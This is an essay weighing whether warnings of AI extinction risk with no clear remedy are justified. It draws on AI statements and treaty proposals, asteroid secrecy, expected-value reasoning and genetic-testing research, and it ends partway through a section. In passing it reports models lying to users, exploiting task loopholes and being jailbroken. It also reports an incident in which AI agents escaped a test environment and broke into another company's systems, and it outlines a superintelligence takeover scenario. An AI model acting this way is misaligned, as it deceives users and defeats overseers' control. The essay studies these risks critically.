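# Whether warnings about AI risk with no available remedy are justified, and what such warnings achieve

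## What it means to warn of a danger that has no remedy

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement warned readers of a danger to everyone alive without telling them what to do about it, such as which law to support or which project to stop.

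A warning without a remedy is a public forecast of serious harm that names no action its audience could take to avert the harm. In the AI debate, such warnings are usually about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual source of this risk is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Experts disagree widely about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Critics say such warnings spread fear and change nothing. Defenders reply that fear can create the will to find a remedy,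 or that people have a right to know in any case.

Much of this quarrel turns on the words "no remedy", which can mean four different things:

- *Unavertable harm*: nothing that anyone does could prevent it. An asteroid too large and too near to deflect would be a case.
- *Unknown remedy*: something might prevent the harm, but nobody yet knows what.
- *Blocked remedy*: people know what would prevent the harm, but those with the power to do it will not, at least for now.
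- *Undelivered remedy*: a remedy exists, but the warner does not name it, or the people listening cannot use it.

### What nobody yet knows how to do

Most technical warnings about superintelligence concern alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," write Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. Their reasons concern how developers make these systems. An automated training process sets a modern model's weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Engineers cannot tell from these numbers why the model did something, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues add that easier problems also remain unsolved. Some inputs, called jailbreaks, still get models to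 produce output their developers tried to prevent, and some models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users.

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that warns of existential risk, made much the same claim in a press article that Holmes (2026) reposted to a mailing list. He said that developers lack satisfactory methods of aligning or controlling their current systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was concerned about misuse rather than alignment when he left Google in 2023. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) repeats his remark that it was "hard to see" how anyone could keep bad actors from using AI for bad things.

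These statements describe present ignorance, which can end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, writes in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of the obstacles to alignment, that he does not claim any of them would be impossible for human science to overcome given a hundred years. He gives an example from the history of neural networks. For decades most researchers built them with the sigmoid, a complicated function that transmits training signals badly, before finding that a far simpler rule (keep a number if it is positive, otherwise replace it with zero) works much better. In his view, alignment may have equally simple answers, but humanity does not yet have the textbook that will contain them and must get superintelligence right on the first critical try.

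Even in his bleakest public text, Yudkowsky does not claim that the harm is unavertable. Jeffrey Ladish summarises the text in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed, because nobody has a plausible strategy for alignment, and that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, p/(1 − p), and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%, since each doubles the odds. This gives someone who thinks the chance of survival is tiny a reason to keep working, but it assumes that work can change the chance, which a believer in unavertable harm denies. Ladish accepted the odds for the sake of argument but found the mood demotivating. He preferred an image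 from card games, where an "out" is a card that would still win.

Listeners can easily miss the difference. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Wong (2025) described the pessimists as drifting toward "a sort of fatalism" and quoted Nate Soares, MIRI's president, as saying "We've run out of time." Soares was talking about technological safeguards, and within a month he and Yudkowsky had published a book that proposes a different kind of remedy.

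### What governments will not yet do

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that training favours systems that pursue goals, because they do better at many tasks. In the book's account, developers cannot specify which goals emerge, and it is vanishingly unlikely that these will match human values. A superintelligence would want resources that people need to live, and it would win them as a chess program beats a human player, by moves the loser cannot predict. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, concludes that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

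The warning is conditional, but critics tend to drop the "if". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes the book and the scenario "AI 2027" as asserting that superintelligent AI "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". That summary makes the book sound like a prophecy, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a reason not to build superintelligent AI. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

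*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* describes how a ban could work by examining three inputs to AI progress. The first is advanced chips, which only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can fabricate, and one of the key machines for making them comes only from the Dutch company ASML. The second is the use of chips in bulk. As of August 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 of them, in data centres that satellites can spot and that can draw as much power as a small city. The third is better algorithms, which depend on specialists who may number only in the hundreds or low thousands, and governments could slow their development by outlawing certain research. The paper presents all this as a first draft for experts in international law to correct.

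Scher and colleagues turned the idea into a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the upper limit, so the treaty would forbid new training runs on a scale that companies have already passed. People could keep using existing systems. The purpose of this blocked remedy is to give researchers time, possibly decades, in which they might find the remedy that is still unknown, a solution to alignment.

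Scher and colleagues believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist. They expect a partial version to achieve little, because if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Enforcement would demand still more of governments. In his 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and he and Soares repeat in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that signatories may have to use military force.

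A measure on these terms may not count as a known remedy. Its proponents know what they want states to do, but nobody has shown that states could be brought to do it or that such a regime would hold for decades. Other people who take the danger seriously favour different measures, such as licensing, a joint international project or stronger defences. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the obstacle is disbelief. They argue that leaders who understood that a superintelligence would kill them and their children would sign the treaty and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives. If that is right, warning people is part of the remedy, because warnings are meant to remove the disbelief that blocks the ban. If leaders would keep racing even when convinced, because each distrusts the others, a warning does much less.

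A remedy that is blocked now can also become impossible later. As algorithms improve, a dangerous system will need fewer chips, and inspectors will find it harder to detect the people building one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that governments may eventually be unable to stop superintelligence. If no one had solved alignment by then, anyone giving a truthful warning would come close to announcing harm that no one could prevent.

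### What the listener does not get

The 2023 statement belongs to neither of these groups. Several signatories had remedies in mind but left them out. A week earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the organisers did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. The Columbia Journalism Review was more critical, saying the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

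Leaving a remedy out of the May statement probably helped it gain signatures, because executives who are building a technology can more easily agree that it is dangerous than agree to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few came from the leading AI companies, whose heads signed the May statement. The letters differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

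A warning may also offer a remedy that only some listeners can use. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he had proposed no legislation and identified no project that anyone could shut down. He mainly urged researchers inside the AI companies to consider calling for different conditions. When a friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse, Forlini had no advice from Coxon to pass on.

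Psychologists who study fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, have terms for what the arts reporter lacked. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the threat. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the threat.

Campaigners against superintelligence do more to convince people that they can act (self-efficacy) than that acting would help (response efficacy). ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers visitors a tool for writing to their lawmakers that it says takes one to three minutes, so almost anyone can feel able to use it. It is harder to believe that one more email lowers the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares try to address the weakness of the single person by asking readers to pledge to march in Washington only if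 100,000 people make the same pledge. Their book is a borderline case of a warning without a remedy, because a head of government could act on its main proposal, but an ordinary reader can only join an effort to persuade one.

### Two separate questions

Some of the disagreement seems to arise because people have different ones of these four meanings in mind. Forlini's complaint is about an undelivered remedy, which a warner with a proposal can supply in an extra paragraph. A researcher who says that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence can't do that, except perhaps by asking for time or more research. The defence that warnings create political will fits a blocked remedy best. It doesn't work for unavertable harm, which political will can't prevent, so a defender has to argue from what people are owed.

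Hendrycks and his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, gave both sorts of reason for the 22-word statement. The Center wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts were worried, meaning that everyone would know it, know that others knew it, and so on. This reason depends on the statement having those effects, which it might not. Hendrycks also gave a reason that would hold even if nobody changed their behaviour. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

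Whether a speaker was justified in giving a warning is a separate question from what the warning achieved. A forecaster who has good evidence of a 30% chance of flooding is right to say so, even if the river stays within its banks and the warning turns out to be a false alarm. A reckless prophet may, by luck, frighten a town into repairing its dam. Yudkowsky judges his own book by its results. He told the *New York Times*, in an interview that The Decoder quotes in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, that he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty. Most books fail a test that severe, including some that their authors were right to publish.

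Many people suspect AI executives of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a danger is no less real because someone profits from mentioning it. That is true, but most listeners cannot judge the technical case themselves and have to decide whom to trust, so a speaker's motive is some evidence of how far to rely on what they say.

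The results of a warning need more than one measure. A warning can make people say they are worried without raising the salience of the issue, which is how high they rank it among the things they care or vote about. Politicians have more reason to respond to salience than to worry. In his Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Scott Alexander notes that MIRI and its more moderate allies each say what they honestly believe, and that each side also thinks its own manner persuades better. MIRI expects the public to respond to a blunt and unambiguous case. The moderates expect bluntness to lose them the cooperation they need from academics, companies and officials. The sincerity of both sides doesn't show which of them is right about the audience.

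## The argument that a warning must offer a way out

In February 2003 Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, told a press conference in Denver that the public would be better off not hearing about some asteroids. He was describing an asteroid big enough to cause extinction, which nobody could intercept or escape by moving. Amos (2003), in *Preparing for The Big One*, quotes his conclusion that "ignorance for the populace is bliss".

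Sommer argues that people benefit from a warning because of what they can then do, and in this case they can do nothing. The warning would still cause public panic and, as he put it in The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, leave policymakers "scurrying around before the thing actually hits". He concludes that nobody should issue a warning that does harm and no good.

Dye (2003) reports in *The Time Is Now* that the remark angered so many people that Sommer stopped giving interviews on the subject. Lee Clarke, a sociologist of disasters at Rutgers University, said that he would want to know and that no bureaucrat should keep the news from him. He also disputed Sommer's facts. He told Amos that panic is very rare in disasters, and he thought the collapse of the World Trade Center did not kill more people mainly because people did not panic. This weakens Sommer's case,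 though perhaps not by much. Clarke's evidence comes from disasters in which people could get out or help each other, which may be a poor guide to months of waiting for an impact that nobody can stop, and it does not address the point about scurrying policymakers.

A year later Sommer gave a more careful version of the argument at a conference on planetary defence. Morrison (2004), in *NEO News (02/27/04) Planetary Defense Part 3*, summarises the talk, which dealt mostly with asteroids that might or might not hit. Many warnings about such asteroids will be false alarms, which impose costs and bring no benefit. Sommer thought that if false alarms reduced world output by even a minuscule amount, the loss would far outweigh the direct benefits of reducing the asteroid hazard. World output was then roughly $40 trillion a year, so a fall of one hundredth of one per cent would have cost about $4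 billion.

He listed three ways to reduce these costs: control the information, restrict the surveys that look for asteroids, or demonstrate an ability to deflect one. Sommer (2004), the dissertation he published that June, analyses the last of these with a cost-benefit model and calls it "social reassurance by means of a demonstrated mitigation capability". Although he became notorious for recommending silence, he also studied the case for building a remedy, largely for its calming effect. In the talk he said that a defence need not work. His example was the Patriot missile system in the 1991 Gulf War, which in his account never intercepted an Iraqi missile but reduced fear in Israel and kept the country out of the war. This should worry anyone who applies his argument to AI, because an AI company could calm the public with an impressive safety programme that did nothing to make superintelligence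 safe.

The dissertation also criticises other people who argue about rare catastrophes for mentioning the low probability and then reasoning only about the consequences, and for often treating uncertain costs as zero. Sommer adds that people who warn of a hazard should not stand to benefit from the warning.

### The same complaint about AI

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, criticised the 22-word extinction statement in a 2023 article for *The Conversation*. He accepted that the signatories were reputable, well-meaning scientists. But he wrote that wording like theirs was bound to cause alarm, and that they had given no tangible scenario of how AI could lead to extinction.

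Cristianini was asking for a mechanism rather than a remedy, but it is hard to design a remedy without knowing the mechanism. An official who hears only that AI could cause extinction can't tell whether to secure the laboratories that synthesise DNA, keep software away from nuclear weapons or limit the training of new models. Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. If a superintelligence would win by moves that people cannot foresee, nobody can describe the mechanism, but a warner can still tell people not to build the superintelligence.

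The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to doomsday talk more generally. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that fear of hypothetical disasters can cause real ones. His examples include American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, a fear that fed the nuclear arms race, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified by the possibility of an Iraqi nuclear weapon. He also says that people can only pay attention to and worry about so much, and that those who think humanity is doomed have no reason to make sacrifices for its future.

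For the last point Pinker cites a survey by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looks grim, so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". This is weak evidence about what warnings do, because the survey did not test whether hearing one makes anyone fatalistic. Almost 80% of all respondents also agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future, which means many people must have held both the gloomy view and the activist one.

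Forlini made the sharpest recent version of this complaint in her article on Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. She complained that he had offered no legislation, no project to shut down, no emails or screenshots, and no names of leaders who should step down. Without such details, she argued, he was more likely to create anxiety than change. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who expected the fear to produce "terrible policy". Forlini still saw value in Coxon speaking out, because it made it easier for other researchers to do the same, but she wanted them to be more specific.

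Coxon's own words support only part of her charge that he "doesn't say" what people should do. In his thread, most of which appears in RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026), he wrote that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing one might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He was more hopeful about the American companies. CTech quotes him as saying that "warning shots" had made agreements between them on the pace of development more viable. He meant events like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview, summarised in the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*,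 he said that no company could responsibly develop AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

So Coxon did name a remedy, though only in passing. He did not say who would impose the ban, how long it would last or how anyone would enforce it. Researchers at the AI companies can at least act on his one direct request, but Forlini's description is fair for most of the other people who saw the post. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has more power than most of them, partly supplied what the post lacked. Fortune (2026) reports that he agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development.

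Her demand for proof partly misses what Coxon was claiming. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He therefore had no such misconduct to document, at least at Anthropic. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains Coxon's complaint that the safety work is real but inadequate, and that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Leaked emails about a broken rule would support a different accusation.

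Evidence about the state of alignment research would better support Coxon's claim, and some appeared the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger is well placed to know whether his employer has a plan, but the probability is a personal estimate and deserves less weight.

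Coxon also comes fairly close to meeting Sommer's standard that warners should not profit from their warnings. He left Anthropic two months before any of his stock would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. The executives who signed the 2023 statement fall further short, because they were selling the technology they warned about.

### Writing the argument as a rule

The disagreement is easier to see as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the forecast is right, and *q* the added chance, compared with silence, that people then avert the harm. Let *L* be the loss if they do not, and *c* the cost of warning. The rule is to warn only if

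*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that the warning can be expected to prevent. In Sommer's asteroid example, *q* is zero, so the left side is zero however probable the impact and however many people it would kill, and any *c* above zero is too high. Forlini and Cristianini think that alarm makes *c* high and that vagueness keeps *q* low, though they do not claim that *q* is zero. Pinker's examples suggest that *q* can fall below zero.

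Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Efficient Warnings*, weigh benefits against costs in a similar way for warnings about products such as cigarettes. They point out that a warning that mentions a product's dangers but not its benefits tends to push people away from it. The same is true of AI, so *c* includes more than the distress of the people who hear the warning. If a false alarm led governments to halt a useful technology for twenty years, *c* would include every illness it would have cured in that time.

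Suppose that *p* is 0.1, roughly the bottom of Hubinger's range, and that *q* is one in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, the warning can be expected to save

0.1 × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 lives.

Forlini counted 150 million views of Coxon's post. If the worry from each view did as much harm as losing an hour of life, which seems a high estimate for reading a few paragraphs, the total would be about 17,000 years, or some 430 people each losing forty years. On these numbers the post is worth publishing, and it would break even if *q* were about one in 1.9 million. The calculation leaves out any harm from bad policy, which could be far larger than the harm from worry.

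The result depends heavily on *p*. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand, the same warning would save 8 expected lives, and the worry alone would outweigh that benefit. A smaller *p* may not make *c* much smaller. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that people who picture a bad outcome often pay little attention to how likely it is, which leads to excessive worry and unjustified changes in behaviour. A warning of a remote danger could therefore do nearly as much harm as a warning of a likely one. Sunstein adds that the same neglect can lead people to treat a real risk as if it did not exist, which may also reduce *q*.

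### Who can know that *q* is zero

Sommer's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but forecasters can rarely make those assumptions, even about asteroids. Clark Chapman, an asteroid scientist who spoke at the same meeting in Denver, said that engineers could push a threatening asteroid out of the way if they had enough time. He was less confident about comets, which become visible only near Jupiter, a few months to a year before they reach the Earth. A large comet certain to hit the Earth is probably the closest real case to Sommer's example.

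Sommer also discusses uncertain cases, and says in the Independent's report that high uncertainty gives officials "an opportunity to spin the problem to avoid global panic". But uncertainty is a reason to speak, because the people most likely to prove officials wrong need to know about the object. Other observatories can check whether it will hit, and other engineers can look for a way to deflect it.

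Nobody can calculate the outcome of AI development the way astronomers calculate an orbit. To know that *q* is zero, a forecaster would have to know that no researcher will find an alignment method in time and that no government or company will slow down because of anything the forecaster says. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan does not establish either of these things. In the example above, someone who wanted to stay silent would need to be confident that *q* was below one in 1.9 million, and nobody can predict the effects of a speech that precisely.

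The rule leaves out the harm that silence can do. People who learn that experts hid a fatal danger from them would have good reason to disbelieve the next reassurance. So many people have already warned about AI that silence is hardly an option any more. Someone like Coxon therefore has to judge how much one more warning would add to the hundreds before it, which is likely to be much less than the first one added. Forlini's article opens with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". Coxon could still hope to add something, because a resignation by someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic is rarer than a signature on an open letter.

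### How a guessed number can justify anything

Showing that *q* is one in a million is as hard as showing that it is zero. Astronomers can measure an orbit, but the figure of one in a million is made up, and with 8 billion lives on the left side, almost any made-up figure satisfies the rule. Suppose an astrologer's prophecy of doom has one chance in a million of being right, and there is one chance in a thousand that publishing it would save everyone. Under the rule, publishing it is worth 8 expected lives, which is enough to justify printing a leaflet. If *L* also includes people not yet born, say 10¹⁶ of them, then a *p* of 0.1 and a *q* of one in a trillion, which nobody can tell from zero, give 1,000 expected lives.

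Yudkowsky himself described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger can extract anything from a person who multiplies tiny probabilities by vast stakes, just by naming larger stakes. The problem doesn't apply to *p* in AI warnings, because 10% is not a tiny probability, but it still applies to *q* if *q* is a guess.

Boslough (2019) notes that some people find cost-benefit analysis too restrictive when the future of the planet is at stake, and would accept costs above the probability-weighted benefit. For warnings, the rule seems too permissive. It already justifies nearly all of them, and a looser rule would leave no ground for rejecting the astrologer's. It would be more useful to ask the warner for a reason to believe in *q*: who might act differently, what they could do, and why this message would persuade them. "Somebody might do something" is not much of an answer,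 but Coxon could give a modest one, since he was addressing researchers whose employers depend on them.

### When a warning makes things worse

A warning can also lower the chance of averting the harm. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are racing to get there first, because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". If he is right, the company keeps building partly because its people believe in the danger. A warning might add a competitor to the race if it convinces another government or company that superintelligence is near and will give enormous power to whoever builds it.

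Suppose a warning has three chances in a million of bringing about a treaty that saves everyone, and two in a million of wrecking one that would otherwise have succeeded. The net *q* is one in a million, and the example again gives 800 lives saved. If the second figure is instead four in a million, the result is 800 lives lost. High stakes, which are often offered as a reason to speak, multiply the harm from a counterproductive warning as much as the good from a helpful one. The case for speaking therefore depends on whether *q* is above or below zero, and multiplying by 8 billion doesn't change its sign.

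A vague warning can do some good and still be the wrong one to give, because silence is rarely the only alternative. Suppose *p* is still 0.1, and *q* was one in a million for Coxon's post but would have been three in a million for a version with a concrete request. Publishing the vague version would then have saved 1,600 fewer lives in expectation. He could have followed it with a second post, but he could not count on reaching as many people again. This is the best way to understand Forlini's complaint, and it does not require her to show that the post did harm. A speaker should choose the available message with the largest expected net benefit.

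Proposing a specific law has risks too. It gives opponents something to attack, and people who agree about the danger may disagree about the law. A researcher who trains models may know little about legislation, and a bad proposal from him could discredit the warning. He may do better to describe the danger and leave the drafting to others, provided somebody does it.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022, deals with the case where *q* looks hopelessly small. Jeffrey Ladish's image of playing to one's outs was a reply to this post. The post declares survival unattainable and says that people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Yudkowsky measures dignity in the log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit.

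Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. A project that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 999, a chance of just under 0.2%. That improvement is small, but ten such doublings bring the odds to 1,024 to 999, a chance of about 51%. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking whether humanity would survive with enough bits of dignity. He answers yes, but tells the reader not to hope for it.

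He chose this unit because he thinks the chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve. When a great many things are going wrong, fixing one of them hardly changes that chance, while the same fix would matter a lot if survival and failure were about equally likely. On a scale of log odds the curve becomes a straight line, so equal improvements count equally whatever the starting odds. This assumes something about how alignment work improves the odds, and there are no past superintelligences to test it against.

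Under the break-even rule, the same gain in bits can have very different values. With 8 billion lives at stake, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about 8 million expected lives, while raising it from 50% to 67% is worth about 1.3 billion, or 167 times as much. Each doubles the odds and so gains one bit, but anyone who had to choose between them should choose the second. Saving 8 million expected lives is also an excellent reason to work on a project, even without measuring progress in log odds. The benefit of log odds is mainly psychological, because they show progress while the ordinary probability still rounds to zero.

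Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from responding to bad odds with wishful plans. Someone who makes three convenient assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing. He argued against desperate and unethical acts, which he expected to fail and to leave humanity with less dignity.

Ladish objected to the mood, which the post's title encourages because most people associate dying with dignity with accepting death. Yudkowsky rejects that reading in the post, because acceptance would not improve the odds of survival. But many more people see a title than read the explanation under it, and a phrase that needs immediate correction is a poor choice for a message meant to keep people working.

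Others, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, disputed the forecast. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replied to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's longer case for pessimism. Christiano agreed with much of it but thought Yudkowsky's confident claims went well beyond his arguments. If Christiano is right, "Death with Dignity" understated the chance of survival and risked driving away people whose work would have mattered most.

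The post's wording also conflicts with its measure of dignity. If survival were unattainable, the odds would be zero, doubling them would still give zero, and no project could earn any dignity. The scheme makes sense only if the chance of survival is small but real, which is a less dramatic claim. The April 1 date also made it hard to know how literally to take the post. When an imagined reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate.

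## What people are owed when nothing can be done

Sommer advised keeping quiet about an unstoppable asteroid, and Lee Clarke objected to bureaucrats keeping such news from him. Clarke was in effect answering yes to the question Amos asked in his report, whether people have "a right to know". His objection was that an official who hides such news wrongs the people he hides it from, even if they would have died on the same day either way. The break-even rule leaves out this wrong because it counts only the harm that a warning averts.

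Clarke's words support a right not to have officials withhold the truth. Someone who classified the asteroid's orbit, or told reporters that all was well, would violate that right. An astronomer who did not announce the news might not, so anyone who thinks experts must speak up needs further reasons.

### Honesty, consent and time to plan

When a reporter asks an expert whether the world is in danger, a reassuring lie misleads everyone who trusts the answer. That rules out the "spin" Sommer suggested for uncertain cases. Silence is harder to judge. If the public expects astronomers to speak up about dangerous asteroids, the astronomers know that people will take their silence as good news.

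Consent matters more for AI than for asteroids, because nobody is responsible for an asteroid. A company that builds a system it thinks might kill people exposes them to a risk they haven't agreed to, much as a surgeon would by operating without describing the dangers. People can't object to a risk they have never heard of, but telling them about it isn't the same as getting their consent, since most have no way to refuse and eight billion people can't each have a veto. The duty to tell them falls mainly on the company, and a departing employee such as Coxon takes it on only to the extent that the company says too little.

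People may also want to use their remaining time differently. The more confident a forecast is, the more it helps them do so if it is right, and the more it harms them if it is wrong. Suppose a woman of 35 believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Money she saves for retirement loses about a tenth of its expected value to her, which is a reason to save slightly less. At 90%, it loses nine tenths of its value, and spending it now starts to look sensible. But if she spends it and the forecast is wrong, she reaches old age without a pension.

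### Screening for a disease that nobody can treat

Doctors have long faced a similar problem in screening, where a health service looks for early disease among people who have not complained of any. In 1968 Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles for screening. The second is that there should be an accepted treatment for patients with recognised disease. They thought this was perhaps the most important of the ten, because telling people about a condition that early treatment does not improve can harm them.

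Wilson and Jungner gave lung cancer as an example. In at least one survey, patients whose cancer was found early by mass X-ray lived little or no longer than patients who came in with symptoms. They therefore doubted that mass screening was useful, and preferred to teach the public about the risks of smoking, which people could do something about.

This resembles Sommer's argument, and a public warning resembles screening in that it reaches people who never asked for it. But Wilson and Jungner were writing about whether to look for disease. A health service that follows their advice does not offer the test, which is different from telling a worried patient that he is well. The health service also did not cause the disease. Wilson and Jungner's principle is a reason against broadcasting bad news that nobody can use, but it does not excuse an expert who answers dishonestly or an AI company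 that hides a risk it is creating.

### Who wants to know about Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease slowly destroys nerve cells, affects movement, thought and behaviour, and eventually kills. It has no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and since 1993 adults have been able to learn with near certainty from a direct genetic test whether they will develop the disease.

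Most people at risk of Huntington's disease do not take the predictive test for it. In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) collected records from all 23 British centres that offer the test. They estimated that 17.4% of people at 50% risk took it between 1994 and 2014, about 8,400 of roughly 48,000. Nobody has a full register of families with the disease, so they inferred the 48,000 from its prevalence and the typical number of at-risk relatives per patient. Studies using the same method found 15.4% in the Australian state of Victoria and 12.3% to 14.6% in Northern Ireland.

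Not everyone who goes untested has chosen ignorance. Some people do not know that a relative has the disease, and others live far from a clinic or worry about money and stigma. But *Huntington's disease* (2024), a primer for general physicians, gives the lack of a treatment that alters the disease as the main reason for low uptake. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists fear of a bad result, worry about the effect on children and a simple decision not to know as reasons for declining the test.

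The minority who take the test mostly want something other than treatment. Among the roughly 4,700 people whose reasons Baig and colleagues had on record, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty, 57.7% wanted to plan their future, 38.3% wanted information for relatives, and 23.0% were deciding about having children. Only 9.6% mentioned hope of future treatments. People could give several reasons, but the figures show that information can be worth having even when it can't save anyone. *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* (2025) points out that after a positive result, carriers no longer wonder whether they will fall ill, but they still don't know when, or how fast the disease will progress.

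Before the tests became available, many doctors feared that bad news would drive people to suicide. Almqvist and colleagues (1999), in *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*, asked testing centres around the world how often people killed themselves or tried to. Of 4,527 people who took a test, 5 killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 entered hospital for psychiatric reasons, 44 people in all, or 0.97%. All five who died already had signs of the disease, as did about half of the others, so the illness may explain part of the total. Alzforum's *Early Onset Familial AD* puts the rate at about 2% among those who learned they carried the mutation, and notes that the centres lost touch with 119 people.

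The test result probably did contribute to some of these crises. Of the 13 people without symptoms who had one within a year of the test, 11 had received bad news. A recent psychiatric history and unemployment were also associated with higher risk. The survey covered only people who took the test, so it can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and it counted emergencies, not ordinary unhappiness.

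### What happened when researchers told people their risk

The REVEAL trial gives a better test of ordinary distress because it randomly assigned who got the information. The trial, reported in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer’s Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009), recruited healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of the disease without making it certain. Knowing whether they carried it brought the volunteers no medical benefit, and counsellors told them so beforehand.

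The researchers took blood from all 162 participants, then told 111 of them their genotype and a personal estimate of risk. The other 51 learned only the risk for people of their age and sex with an affected parent. Questionnaires at six weeks, six months and a year measured how both groups felt. The table gives averages over the year, adjusted for differences between the groups at the start. The last column compares only the 53 people who learned they carried ε4 with those who were not told their genotype. The brackets give the range of differences that is plausible given the data.

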